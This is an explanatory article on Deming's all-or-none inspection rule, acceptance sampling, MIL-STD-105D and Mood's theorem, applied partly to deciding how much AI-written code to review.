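# Deming's all-or-none inspection rule and the economics of full versus spot review

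## Inspection, defects and the question of how much to check

The all-or-none rule is a result in quality control about how much of a stream of similar items to inspect. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician best known for the quality methods he taught in Japan after the Second World War, argued that the cheapest policy overall is to inspect either every item or none, depending on two costs and one defect rate. He gave the rule its own chapter in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), titled "Plan for Minimum Average Total Cost for Test of Incoming Materials and Final Product". Most of his cases come from factories, but the argument also applies to bank transactions, legal citations or computer code, as long as the items arrive in quantity and somebody can check them one at a time.

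If a software team receives a thousand AI-written code changes in a week, its engineers can read all of them, which might take the whole week. They can read none and accept everything into the product, mistakes included. Or they can read some, perhaps one in ten, which feels like the prudent compromise.

Software teams now have to decide how much AI-written code to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of changes carried the company's AI-authorship label, each reviewer was handling roughly twice as many changes as before, and a growing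 share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Reverts (changes that the company later undid) stayed flat, so the lighter review did no visible damage in that period, although reverts only record mistakes that somebody noticed. The reviewers' capacity determined how much people read. Deming's rule is an attempt to answer the separate question of whether that amount was worth paying for.

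### The working vocabulary

An *item* is one unit of output that someone can check by itself, such as a code change, a machined part or a bank transaction. It need not be a physical object. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), the military standard known as MIL-STD-105D, covers records and administrative procedures as well as components and supplies. *Review*, or inspection, means checking an item for defects before anyone uses it.

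A *defect* is a fault that will cause a loss later if nobody catches it. This definition follows Deming, who wrote that if a part inspectors call defective would cause no trouble later in production or for the customer, the firm has not yet worked out what it means by defective. The military definition is broader. It covers any departure from the specified requirements and grades defects from minor to critical. A badly named variable in a code change breaks the style guide, so it is a minor defect in the military sense, but it is a defect in Deming's sense only if the name later misleads somebody into a mistake that causes a loss.

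Items usually come in a *batch*, called a lot in the older literature. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, the Bell Laboratories engineers who did most to make sampling systematic, wanted each batch to contain only pieces from a common source, made under the same essential conditions. They suggested an hour's, half a day's or a day's production as a convenient size. For code, a batch might be one day's changes from one model working on one product. The items left in a batch after an inspector takes a sample are the *remainder*.

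In *full review*, the team reads all thousand changes, and in *spot review* it reads a random sample of them, say a hundred. Reading the hundred that look riskiest is a different practice, because that choice uses some information about the changes.

The *defect rate*, p, is the average share of items that are defective before review. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, illustrate the measure with a batch of 1,000 lamps of which 10, or 1%, are too dim. In Deming's rule, p is an average over many batches, and the rate in a single batch can easily be higher or lower. A process that averages 1% will sometimes produce seven bad lamps in a thousand and sometimes fourteen.

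Two costs complete the list. The *review cost*, k1, is the cost of checking one item, and the *escape cost*, k2, is the extra loss when a defective item gets through unchecked. William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company in New York told Deming that checking a transaction in one section of the bank cost 25 cents, while correcting an error later, if that section let it pass, cost $500 on average. In another of Deming's cases, a car maker pays $40 to repair an engine that fails an early test and $1,000 to repair one that fails after further assembly. The escape cost is the extra $960, because the firm would have paid the first $40 anyway.

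A process is in *statistical control* when its variation is stable and random, so its past defect rate can be used to predict its future rate. The idea goes back to Walter Shewhart, a physicist whom the Bell System assigned in 1924 to make sense of inspection records from one of its factories. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*, Shewhart found that the old records were of little use for predicting future output, and that some variation is inevitable in any repeated action. A manager can, however, distinguish the stable background variation from the special causes that disturb it. A coding model that gets about one change in fifty wrong, month after month on the same kind of task, is in control. If the vendor replaces the model and the error rate triples, the process is out of control, and last month's rate can no longer be used to predict the next one.

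### How a sampling plan works

For most of the twentieth century, the standard way to decide how much to check was *acceptance sampling*. The inspector draws n items at random from a batch and tests them. If at most c are defective, the inspector accepts the batch without testing the rest. If more than c are defective, the inspector in the Dodge-Romig version tests the rest too and corrects or replaces every defective item. In a two-stage form, the inspector draws a second sample if the first is borderline.

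To choose n and c, Dodge and Romig begin with the protection that the buyer wants. In their worked case, the batch holds 1,000 items, the buyer tolerates at most 3% defective, and a batch at that limit should have only a 10% chance of passing on its sample. For each value of c, one sample size n gives this protection. From these pairs, Dodge and Romig pick the one that needs the least testing when quality is at its usual level, which they put at 0.45% defective.

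| Items tested first (n) | Defects allowed (c) | Chance of having to test the remainder | Average number tested per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

A small sample fails so many good batches that the inspector often has to test everything. A very large sample almost never fails a good batch, but it requires many tests every time. The best combination of sample size and acceptance limit is in between, which is to test 170 items and accept the batch if at most two are defective. The software team would then read about 205 changes in an average week instead of the thousand in a full review, with a known limit on the risk of accepting a week's work that contains thirty bad changes.

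The American Society for Quality's *Harold F. Dodge* credits Dodge with putting inspection on a scientific basis "in terms of controllable risks". *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes the method as "the middle of the road" between no inspection and full inspection. Its example of wartime ammunition shows the appeal of sampling. Firing every bullet to test it would leave none to use, but testing none could mean finding out in battle that they don't work.

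The bullet example is a poor guide to code review. Dodge and Romig designed their tables for tests that leave the item intact, because the inspector must test all the remaining items when a sample fails. Deming limited his rule in the same way. Neither applies to bullets, since testing a bullet destroys it. Reading a code change leaves it intact, so full review is always possible at some cost, and the case for spot review has to rest on that cost.

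Dodge and Romig also claimed less for sampling than some of their successors did. They wrote that characteristics vital to a product's function may be unsuitable for sampling if full inspection is feasible. They assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect. They valued their sampling plans partly because the plans gave factories a reason to control quality during production, since a factory whose batches kept failing would have to pay heavily to test the rest of each one.

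### From Bell Laboratories to the military standard

Dodge and Romig's two main ideas were a limit on the defects in a single batch, which came in 1924, and a limit on the average share of defects left in the product after inspection, which followed in 1927. Their tables were used mostly within the Bell System until the war, when the armed services began buying manufactured goods in huge quantities and needed a uniform way to accept or refuse them. Bell Laboratories staff were heavily involved in the early plans, as *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) recounts. Army Ordnance had its own sampling tables by 1942, and that year Stanford University ran an intensive course in statistical quality control for the war industries. Deming and two others developed the course.

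According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, work on sampling tables by the Army, the Navy and a research group at Columbia University came together after the war as MIL-STD-105A, in 1950. Version D followed in 1963. The American National Standards Institute adopted it in 1971, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it with minor changes in 1974. The Department of Defense later dropped its own version in favour of these civilian ones.

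The military plans keep the n-and-c test but organise it around an *acceptable quality level*, the highest average percentage of defective items that the buyer considers satisfactory. Buyer and supplier agree on the level, and the tables give a sample size and an acceptance number for each batch size. If a batch fails, the supplier has to re-examine every unit before offering the batch again. If two out of five consecutive batches fail, a stricter plan applies until five consecutive batches have passed.

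While the wartime tables were spreading, the statistician Alexander Mood published *On the Dependence of Sampling Inspection Plans upon Population Distributions* (1943). He proved that under statistical control, the number of defects in the sample gives no information about the number in the remainder, which is a problem for all the wartime tables. The military standard still went through its revisions. Deming made Mood's theorem part of a general attack on routine sampling, first in *Quality, Productivity, and Competitive Position* (1982) and then in *Out of the Crisis*. He wrote that textbooks, including his own books on sampling, gave the standard plans a prominent place.

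### What Deming objected to

Deming objected to tolerating a set level of defects, arguing that a company that buys under a 3% limit tells its supplier it wants 97 good items and three bad ones in every hundred, and that the supplier will gladly provide them. He had recently met a manufacturer that aimed to send customers no more than 3% defective items, and he pointed out that some customers would get considerably more than that.

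The Department of Defense had tried to prevent this reading. Under a clause of the 1963 standard, naming an acceptable level gives the supplier no right to knowingly deliver a defective unit. But a supplier whose process produces defective units at the agreed rate, without knowing which ones they are, has done nothing wrong, and according to another clause, the plan will accept the great majority of that supplier's batches. Deming's description is unkind but fair as an account of how the acceptable level works.

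Deming also complained that the sampling plans leave out money, which is truer of some plans than of others. Dodge and Romig do minimise the amount of testing, which stands in for the review cost, but only after somebody has fixed the tolerance, and they leave the loss from an escaped defect out of their calculation. Under their preferred plan, a batch of 1,000 at the usual quality of 0.45% contains 4.5 defects on average, and about 3.6 of them get through. That is a very good trade if an escaped defect costs ten dollars and a terrible one if it costs a million. A buyer who chooses a tolerance of 3% over 1% is implicitly putting a price on defects, and the tables offer no way to check that price.

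MIL-STD-105D uses no cost figures. It does let the buyer insist on inspection of every unit for critical defects, those that could endanger people or disable a ship or an aircraft, which is a rough cost judgement. For all other defects, it relies on the acceptable quality level. Deming found it hard to see what the standard was meant to achieve, apart from penalising suppliers financially when their quality slipped. He suspected that most uses of either set of tables were a formality to satisfy a contract.

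He backed the complaint with a case adapted from Latzko. A subassembly arrives in batches of 1,500. Testing one takes about two hours and costs $24, about 2% are defective, and replacing a defective one at final inspection costs $780. Letting them all through therefore costs an average of $15.60 per subassembly (0.02 × $780), against $24 for testing every one. Deming advised against testing and said that following MIL-STD-105D would double the minimum cost. By his own figures, it could add at most about 54%, because with a steady 2% defect rate, testing only some of the subassemblies costs between $15.60 and $24 apiece. Following the standard would still waste money, and a buyer would have no reason to notice, because the procedure doesn't take the cost of testing or replacement into account.

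Deming borrowed a remark from the statistician Francis Anscombe, who said it was time to find out what the problem really was and solve it as well as possible, and to stop inventing a substitute that has an exact solution but no relevance. For Deming the real problem was to minimize the average total cost of reviewing items and letting defects through. In his rule, p is the defect rate, k1 is the cost of reviewing one item, and k2 is the cost of each defect that escapes. A team should check nothing when p is below the break-even rate, k1/k2, and everything when p is above it. The share of items to check jumps from none to all at that rate, rather than rising gradually as defects become more common or more expensive.

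## The rule and the arithmetic behind it

Deming derived the rule under four conditions for a factory that buys parts and builds them into a larger product. He considered one kind of part at a time. The factory tests every finished product before shipping it. A defective part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does. The supplier provides a stock of spares to replace any defective parts.

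Under these conditions a defective part never reaches a customer. The final test catches it, and somebody has to take the product apart, fix it, put it back together and test it again. The escape cost k2 is the cost of that work. Deming knew that some defects, such as those in chrome plating, pass any affordable test and appear months later in the customer's hands. His remedy was to improve the process. Faulty code can also pass the automated tests and then fail in use. The arithmetic still applies to such defects, but k2 then has to cover the harm to users, which is much harder to estimate than a mechanic's time.

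The supplier adds the price of the spares to the invoice, so the factory pays for them however much it inspects. Deming therefore left their cost out of his calculation, along with every other cost that doesn't depend on the decision to inspect.

### The cost of checking one part

If an inspector checks a part chosen at random from a delivery, the factory pays k1 for certain. With probability p the part is defective, and the inspector must find a good replacement at an average cost of k. If nobody checks the part, the factory pays nothing at first, but with probability p the product fails its final test, and the factory pays k2 for the repair as well as k for the replacement.

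| Decision | Average cost per part |
|---|---|
| Check | k1 + kp |
| Don't check | p(k2 + k) |
| Extra cost of checking | k1 − p·k2 |

The replacement cost k drops out of the last line because a defective part needs replacing whether somebody finds it early or late. That leaves the cost of a check, k1, minus the average loss it prevents, p·k2. The two are equal at the break-even rate, p = k1/k2, and a check saves more than it costs only when p is above that rate. If k1 is larger than k2, the break-even rate is over 100%, so checking never pays.

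The comparison is sometimes easier to use when stated as the cost of catching one defect. If a share p of the parts is defective, an inspector has to check 1/p parts on average to find one defect, so each catch costs k1/p. Full review saves money if that is less than k2. With a $5 check and a 1% defect rate, each catch costs $500, and the manager only has to decide whether an escaped defect would cost more than that.

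The average cost of finding a good spare, k, does not affect the choice. Spares can be defective too, so the inspector may have to test several. Each test finds a good one with probability q = 1 − p, so the average number of tests is 1/q and k = k1/q, where k1 is the cost of one test.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on quality methods, illustrates the rule with a card game. The player deals fifteen cards from a shuffled deck, and every club counts as defective, so p is 25%. In the first round, a check costs $1 and an escaped defect costs $10, so the break-even rate is 10%. Including the checks on replacements, checking all fifteen cards costs $20 on average and checking none costs $42.50. In the second round, a check costs $2 and an escaped defect costs $5, which raises the break-even rate to 40%. Checking every card now costs $40 on average, while checking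 none costs $28.75. The defect rate is the same in both rounds, so the better choice also depends on the costs of checks and escaped defects.

### Why a random fraction never wins

Now suppose that a team checks a random fraction f of the items and lets the rest through. Leaving out the replacement cost kp, which is the same for every f, the average cost per item is

f·k1 + (1 − f)·p·k2

or, rearranged,

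p·k2 + f·(k1 − p·k2).

As the inspected fraction f rises from 0 to 1, the cost changes linearly from p·k2 to k1. The cost is therefore lowest with either no inspection or full inspection, except at the break-even rate, where every fraction costs the same. Inspecting a random fraction can never cost less than the better of the two extremes.

In an invented example, reading a change costs the software team $30 and an escaped defect costs $1,000, so the break-even rate is 3%.

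| Defect rate | Read none | Read 10% | Read half | Read all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 | $21 | $25 | $30 |
| 3% | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 5% | $50 | $48 | $40 | $30 |

At a 5% defect rate, reviewing one change in ten lowers the average cost per change from $50 to $48. Full review would lower it to $30, so the team gets only a tenth of the available saving. At a 2% defect rate, reviewing one change in ten raises the average cost by $1. A team that knows its defect rate can always do better by reviewing every change or none, though spot review may feel like a safe compromise because it is never the most expensive option.

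Deming found a real case at a company that made hard disks. It received aluminium blanks in batches of 1,000, examined 65 from each batch by eye, and rejected the batch if five or more were bad, which rarely happened. About 2.5% of the blanks had visible flaws. Examining one cost 7 cents, and a flawed blank that went into production wasted $11 of work. Deming estimated that the company's plan cost about 39 cents per blank, counting handling damage and flaws that no visual check could find. Examining none would have cost about 40 cents per blank, so the plan saved roughly a penny on each. Examining all of them would have cost about 20 cents per blank, a saving of about 20 cents.

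The argument depends on choosing the items to read at random. The read and unread items then have the same defect rate on average, so the formula can use a single p for both. A reviewer who could pick out a riskier tenth of the items would catch more than a tenth of the defects, and the cost would fall faster than the straight line does.

In Deming's first, cautious version of the rule, the buyer checks nothing if even the worst batch will be below the break-even rate, and everything if even the best batch will be above it. For a process in statistical control, he used only the long-run average p to decide. Some batches will fall on the wrong side of the break-even rate by chance, but the buyer can't tell which ones.

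### Television circuits and bank transactions

A television manufacturer was testing every integrated circuit it bought. Deming asked the engineer in charge how many defective circuits the tests found. The engineer said very few, then looked up the figures for recent weeks and found it was one or two in ten thousand. Deming took the midpoint, so p = 0.00015.

Each test cost 30 cents. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost $30, a hundred times as much, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. The actual rate was only 0.015%, which meant the manufacturer spent about $2,000 on tests for each bad circuit it found, to save $30. On average, a test prevented a loss of 0.45 cents (0.00015 × $30), so the manufacturer wasted about 29.6 cents on every circuit. A set contained at least 60 circuits, so the waste came to nearly $18 a set, by Deming's estimate almost a tenth of the manufacturing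 cost.

The engineer favored testing everything because the supplier lacked the equipment for such strict tests and because full inspection seemed to make statistical quality control unnecessary. Deming replied that the supplier was evidently doing very well without the equipment. He also wrote that seeing the calculation was a turning point in the engineer's career.

In William Latzko's bank section, by contrast, the rule favors checking every transaction. A check costs 25 cents and a later correction costs $500, so the break-even error rate is 1 in 2,000. Latzko regarded one error in 1,000 transactions as the best accuracy the section could reach, so p is at least twice the break-even rate. Letting everything through would cost an average of at least 50 cents per transaction, compared with 25 cents for checking each one. This comparison assumes that the checkers catch every error, but Deming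 thought they would find two-thirds at best.

Deming's bank should check all of its work, even though an error rate of one in a thousand may seem too low to justify checking. The television manufacturer's defect rate is lower still, but the two cases differ more in their costs. An escaped error costs the bank 2,000 times as much as a check, while an escaped bad circuit costs the manufacturer only 100 times as much as a check.

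### How much a wrong choice costs

Choosing the wrong extreme multiplies the cost by the ratio of the defect rate to the break-even rate, with the larger divided by the smaller. That ratio is 67 for the television circuits and at least 2 for the bank. When the defect rate is close to the break-even rate, the ratio is barely above 1, so the choice matters little.

Deming's advice about testing car engines contradicts his own formula. The early test costs $20 and the escape cost is $960, so the break-even rate is 1 in 48, or 2.08%. Deming wrote that if 2% of the engines fail the early test, the company should go on testing all of them. But 2% is just below the break-even rate, and by his formula testing loses 80 cents an engine ($20 − 0.02 × $960). He may have mistaken 1 in 50 for a higher rate than 1 in 48. The advice is still defensible, because he wrote elsewhere in the chapter that near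 the break-even rate he would inspect everything to collect information as fast as possible, and 80 cents on a $20 test is a modest price for that. When he changed the escape cost to $500, which would make testing lose $10 an engine, he advised the company to stop.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers faced this choice when checking drafts that an AI had written. The prompt gave them figures that reviewers don't usually have, namely the error rate, the time each lookup took (3 minutes) and the time lost to each escaped error (10 hours). A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so the break-even error rate was 27/600, or 4.5%. In 96% of the reviews, the AI checked either nothing or everything. When the error rate was 10% or more, it always checked every line. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of the reviews, which is about what one would expect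 when a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses an expected 30. At 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. The remaining reviews are harder to justify, because a full check took more than twice the 12 minutes it could be expected to save.

The ratio also explains why MIL-STD-105D could not double the minimum cost in Deming's example of a subassembly that costs $24 to test. The break-even rate there is 24/780, or 3.1%, which is only about 1.5 times the actual rate of 2%, so any sampling plan costs less than about 1.5 times the minimum of $15.60.

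How much less depends on how often batches fail. Brown and Rutemiller (1974) worked this out in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* for processes with a steady defect rate. For a batch of 1,500, the usual sample is 125. If the buyer sets the acceptable level at 1% and the supplier averages 2%, 34.5% of the batches will fail, and after about 23 batches the standard requires sampling to stop until quality improves. While sampling lasts, a buyer who tests each failed batch in full tests about 40% of all the subassemblies, at an average cost of $18.96. If the buyer then tests ten batches in full before going back to sampling, the average rises to about $20.50, which is 31% above the minimum. Deming didn't say which acceptable level he had in mind. With a stricter level of 0.65%, the average would be a little over 40% above the minimum.

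His wider warning that sampling plans can double or triple the minimum cost is correct only when the defect rate, p, is far enough from the break-even rate. For the cost to double, p must be less than half the break-even rate or more than twice it.

In one of Brown and Rutemiller's examples, sampling costs less than inspecting everything or nothing, which looks like a counterexample to the all-or-none rule. Batches of 100 arrive with 4% defective. Inspecting an item costs $1.20 when the whole batch is checked and $1.80 in a sample, because drawing a sample takes extra work. Replacing a defective item costs $10 if inspection finds it and $30 if it turns up later, so the escape cost is $20 and the break-even defect rate is 6% ($1.20 divided by $20). Per item, checking nothing costs $1.20 (4% of $30), full inspection costs $1.60 ($1.20 plus 4% of $10), and the cheapest sampling plan costs $1.18.

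The two-cent difference comes from an accounting slip. Brown and Rutemiller allow $600 for each time sampling has to stop, which they say includes inspecting the next ten batches. Inspecting the 1,000 items in those batches at $1.20 each would cost $1,200, and replacing the 40 defective ones would cost another $400. With $1,600 in place of $600, the plan costs about $1.56 per item, and checking nothing is again the cheapest policy.

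### When a failed product is scrap

Some products can't be repaired. If a manufacturer coats a metal rod and then finds a flaw in the rod itself, it has to sell the finished piece at a lower grade or scrap it. Deming adjusted the rule for this case by letting k2 stand for the average loss on a downgraded or scrapped product.

Checking a rod before coating still costs k1 + kp, which equals k1/q when k = k1/q. Not checking costs p·k2, with no replacement cost because a defective rod means the product is scrapped. k therefore appears only in the cost of checking and no longer cancels. The two costs are equal when p = k1/(k2·q), slightly above the earlier break-even rate.

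In a memorandum to one such company, Deming put the cost of inspecting an uncoated rod at 7 cents and the cost of a ruined piece at $15, with about 1% of the rods bad. Checking none would cost an average of 15 cents a rod and checking all of them 7.07 cents, so at 20,000 rods a week, full inspection would save almost $1,600 weekly. The break-even defect rate was 0.47%, so the company could stop inspecting if the supplier got down to one bad rod in 300.

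With so few bad rods, q is close to 1 and the correction is too small to notice. But if 30% of the items are bad, dividing by q raises the break-even rate by more than 40%, because the inspector rejects so many items before finding a good one. The correction could also be large for a team that discards faulty AI drafts and generates new ones, checking each until one passes.

### Several kinds of item

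Most products contain many kinds of part, with different defect rates and different costs of checking. Deming included a solution by two engineers at AT&T, P. S. Dietz and E. L. Chase. Let K be the extra cost when the assembled product fails, whichever part causes the failure. Let ki be the cost of checking part i, and pi its defect rate. If the defect rates are small, the chance that the product fails is close to the sum of the rates for all the unchecked parts. (Two parts that are each defective 5% of the time give a failure rate of 9.75%, which is close to 10%.) Because the losses add up, the company can decide about each part separately. It should check part i if K·pi is more than ki, so each part has its own break-even defect rate, ki/K.

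In software, the parts could be the different kinds of change in one release. The figures below are again invented, with a failed release costing $1,000.

| Kind of change | Cost to check | Defect rate | Break-even rate | Average loss if unchecked | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help text | $5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | $1 | Check none |
| Screen layout | $30 | 2% | 3% | $20 | Check none |
| Database structure | $60 | 10% | 6% | $100 | Check all |

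For one change of each kind, checking everything costs $95, checking nothing costs $121, and following the rule for each kind costs $81. If the three kinds are equally common, a team following the rule reads a third of its changes. It reads every change of one kind and none of the others, as the rule requires, though this could look like spot review from outside. The all-or-none rule therefore allows partial review, but not random partial review among items the reviewer can't tell apart.

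Small defect rates add up quickly in a product with many parts. If each of the 70 welded joints in a car boot has a 1 in 2,100 chance of failing, one boot in 30 will leak, even though Deming considered a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 marvellous for that kind of welding. Reducing the leaks to one boot in 100 would require a failure rate of 1 in 7,000 per joint. Repairs also cost more as the number of parts grows, because it becomes harder to work out which one failed. Deming concluded that a manufacturer of complicated products can afford full inspection for only a few parts and needs a defect rate at or near zero for the rest.

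### Checking nothing still requires information

Deming warned against "no inspection" for buyers who don't know their defect rate. A buyer who stops checking has to be confident, from past records, that the incoming defect rate will stay below the break-even rate. In a separate section titled "Never be without information", he advised buyers to look at all their incoming material, perhaps skipping a batch now and then, to compare what they find with the supplier's own tests and charts, and to keep separate records for each supplier.

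The television manufacturer knew that only one or two circuits in ten thousand were bad because it had been testing all of them. If it had stopped completely, it would have had no early warning when the supplier changed a process and the rate rose to 3%. Testing one circuit in a hundred, chosen at random, would cost about 18 cents a set, compared with the $18 the manufacturer was wasting. The straight-line formula treats those 18 cents as pure loss because it assumes that p is already known. Deming wanted such samples used to estimate the defect rate in the coming weeks. He rejected using them to decide what to do with the batch they came from if the process was in statistical control. For a process too erratic to predict, he recommended some simple sampling rules by Joyce Orsini.

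Deming also expected full inspection to be temporary. The company with the coated rods was supposed to work with its supplier until the defect rate fell below 0.47%, and then stop inspecting every rod. Emmanuel Papadakis, a specialist in inspection technology, applied the rule to several manufacturing cases in 1985. Full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. But in several cases quality didn't improve as hoped, even over a long period, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely. He also stressed that the rule assumes continuous monitoring with control charts, so that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspection point.

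### The premises

Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the break-even formula "simple and logically unimpeachable", apart from the difficulty of putting a number on the cost of a defect. The algebra is sound, but whether it fits a particular stream of work depends on six premises, most of which are built into the formula f·k1 + (1 − f)·p·k2.

- Defects are independent of one another. The formula gives the unchecked items the defect rate p whatever the reviewers have found in the checked ones. If defects come in clusters, finding one is a reason to look at its neighbours.
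- The defect rate is known and stable. The team has to choose f before it sees the next batch, using a value of p that it learned from earlier ones.
- Reviewers are reliable. The formula charges a checked item k1 and nothing more, so it assumes that the reviewer catches every defect and never rejects a good item.
- The costs are known, and they add up. Ten escaped defects cost ten times as much as one, and the thousandth check costs the same as the first. If either cost changes with volume, the line is no longer straight.
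- There are enough reviewers. Full review is an option only if the team has the hours for it. A team that can read 300 of its thousand changes can't set f to 1, however high the defect rate.
- The producer doesn't react to checking. The formula uses the same p whether the team checks everything or nothing. If a supplier takes more care when it expects inspection, p falls as f rises, and a fraction between the extremes may turn out to be the cheapest.

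## Independent defects: when a sample says nothing about the rest

When defects occur independently at a fixed, known rate, the number found in a sample doesn't help predict the number in the rest. Deming used this result, Mood's theorem of 1943, to justify leaving sample results out of his formula. A reviewer who finds four mistakes in the first ten items will usually want to look harder at the rest, and acceptance sampling formalizes that instinct.

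### Mood's theorem

Suppose that each item a process makes is defective with probability p, regardless of whether earlier items were defective, just as each toss of a weighted coin is independent of the tosses before it. An inspector who draws n items at random from a batch of N then learns nothing about the remaining N − n, because whether one item is defective has no bearing on whether another is.

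Deming set the proof as an exercise with red and white beads, where red stands for defective. Somebody draws a batch of N beads from a container in which a share p is red, putting each bead back before drawing the next, and then takes a random sample of n from the batch. Let s be the number of red beads in the sample and r the number in the remainder, and let q = 1 − p. The probability of any particular pair of counts is

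P(r, s) = [C(N − n, r) · p^r · q^(N − n − r)] × [C(n, s) · p^s · q^(n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s beads out of n. The derivation takes two steps. The chance that the whole batch contains X = r + s red beads is C(N, X) · p^X · q^(N − X). Given that total, the chance that exactly s of them land in the sample is C(n, s) · C(N − n, r) / C(N, X). Multiplying the two makes C(N, X) cancel and leaves the formula above.

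The first bracket is the chance of finding r red beads among any N − n beads from the container, and the second is the chance of finding s red beads among any n. Neither bracket depends on the count in the other, so the two counts are independent.

A software team with a steady 2% defect rate therefore gains nothing by reading 100 of its thousand weekly changes to decide whether to read the other 900. The team will find no defects in the hundred in about one week in eight, and five or more in about one week in twenty. In both kinds of week, the 900 unread changes contain 18 defects on average, give or take about four. If the team reads the rest only after a bad sample, it does the extra work in weeks when the rest are, on average, no worse than usual.

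Deming found the theorem shocking. He concluded that, for a process in good statistical control, an acceptance plan is no better than a coin toss at choosing which batches to inspect in full, and a coin toss costs much less than testing.

The mistake is easy to make because batches with more defects in the sample do have more in total, on average. Weeks with five defects in the sample average 23 in total and weeks with none average 18, but the difference is just the five that the team has already found. In an example from the textbook chapter *Acceptance Sampling*, lots average 4% defective, with the defects spread by chance. The plan rejects 18.5% of the lots, and the accepted ones are still 3.6% defective. By Mood's theorem, even that small improvement comes from the sampled items, because the untested items average 4% defective in accepted and rejected lots alike.

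### What the theorem does to a sampling plan's cost

In another exercise, Deming worked out the average cost of any plan that tests n items from each batch and then either accepts the remainder or checks all of it. Let Q be the share of batches whose remainder is accepted, and p″ the average defect rate in those accepted remainders. Leaving out the cost of replacements, the average cost per item is

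k1 + Q(1 − n/N)(p″·k2 − k1)

This is the cost of full review, k1, adjusted for the items that go unchecked. Each unchecked item saves k1 but adds an average loss of p″·k2. A sampling plan therefore beats full review only if the remainders it accepts have a defect rate below the break-even rate, k1/k2.

By Mood's theorem, p″ equals p for every plan when defects are independent, so no plan can make p″ lower than p by accepting the better batches. Sampling can therefore cost less than full review only when p is below the break-even rate, and in that case checking nothing is cheaper still. The formula becomes the straight line for checking a random fraction of items, and the inspector's rules for accepting and rejecting affect only the size of that fraction.

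### Why a large sample still estimates the remainder

Deming's demonstration uses a paddle with 50 holes to scoop 50 beads from a large stock of red and white ones. The demonstrator treats 20 of the holes as the sample and the other 30 as the remainder, counts the red beads in each part, returns all the beads, stirs and scoops again. After many rounds, a plot of one count against the other shows no relationship. Deming's friend Benjamin Tepping ran the same experiment on a computer, with 100 draws for each of several sizes. The largest was a sample of 1,000 from a batch of 10,000, and again the sample and the remainder were uncorrelated.

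Yet the points in that last plot are all close together. Anyone who saw the share of red beads in a sample of 1,000 could predict the share in the other 9,000 quite accurately, which seems to contradict the theorem.

The contradiction is only apparent, because a sample can resemble the remainder without helping an observer who already knows the defect rate, p, to predict it. When p is 2%, the defective share of a sample of 1,000 typically falls within about 0.4 percentage points of 2%, and that of a remainder of 9,000 within about 0.15. The two shares are similar because both are close to p. An observer who doesn't know p can estimate it from the sample and use that estimate to predict the remainder. But an observer who already knows that p is 2% should predict 2% for the remainder both before and after the draw, even if the sample comes out at 2.5%.

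So a team without good records has reason to take a sample to learn its defect rate. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), Deming distinguished two uses of a sample. An *enumerative* study estimates what is in a given stock of material, such as the value of a shipload of ore, and a complete count would give the exact answer. An *analytic* study is meant to guide action on the process that produced the material. Even a complete count can't determine what action to take, because conditions next month may differ. Estimating the contents of a batch from a sample is enumerative, and Deming had no objection to it.

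### Batches that are too much alike

Independence implies a certain amount of variation between batches. If the batches vary less than that, the usual sampling rule is worse than useless. In a case the statistician I. D. Hill described in 1960, twenty machines make the same part. Nineteen never produce a defect, and the other produces only defective parts. If a worker makes up each batch by taking the same number of parts from every machine, exactly 5% of every batch is defective.

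Suppose that every batch of 100 parts contains exactly five defective ones, that the break-even rate is 4%, and that an inspector tests 20 parts at random. Each defect in the sample then means one fewer among the remaining 80.

| Defects in the sample of 20 | Defects in the other 80 | Rate in the other 80 | Cheaper treatment of the other 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6.25% | Check all |
| 1 | 4 | 5% | Check all |
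| 2 | 3 | 3.75% | Accept |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5% | Accept |

The inspector should accept the remainder after a bad sample and check it after a clean one, the reverse of every standard plan. Deming thought that near-constant batches were not unusual in real factories. He gave the example of a rotating set of twelve stamping dies, one of them damaged. Nearly every piece from that die is bad, so any twelve consecutive pieces contain one defect. (An inspector who notices the pattern can of course stop sampling and pull out every twelfth piece.)

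A manager can check past records to see which way a process leans. Let V be the variance of the number of defects per batch, and p the average defect rate. If defects are independent, V equals N·p·q. In general, the covariance between the number of defects in a random sample and the number in the remainder is

n(N − n)(V − N·p·q) / [N(N − 1)]

Everything here except V − N·p·q is positive, so the sign of the result depends on that term. If batches vary more than chance would produce, a bad sample suggests that the rest of the batch is also worse than average. If they vary less, as in Hill's case, a bad sample suggests that the rest is better than average.

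### How far the all-or-none result extends

Statisticians had long known the all-or-none result for simple plans, such as a single sample from each batch. In 1994, Scott Vander Wiel and Stephen Vardeman proved it for a much wider class of inspection plans under two conditions. First, the items must be independent and identically distributed, meaning each item's quality is a separate draw from the same distribution. Second, the total cost must be the sum of the costs for each item, all calculated in the same way. The result still holds if inspectors make errors, as long as those errors are also independent.

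A reviewer may go through a batch one item at a time and stop at any point. Checking the next item costs k1 and prevents an average loss of p·k2, and nothing found so far changes either number. If the first item is worth checking, so is the last, and a stopping rule based on earlier results cannot improve on checking all or none.

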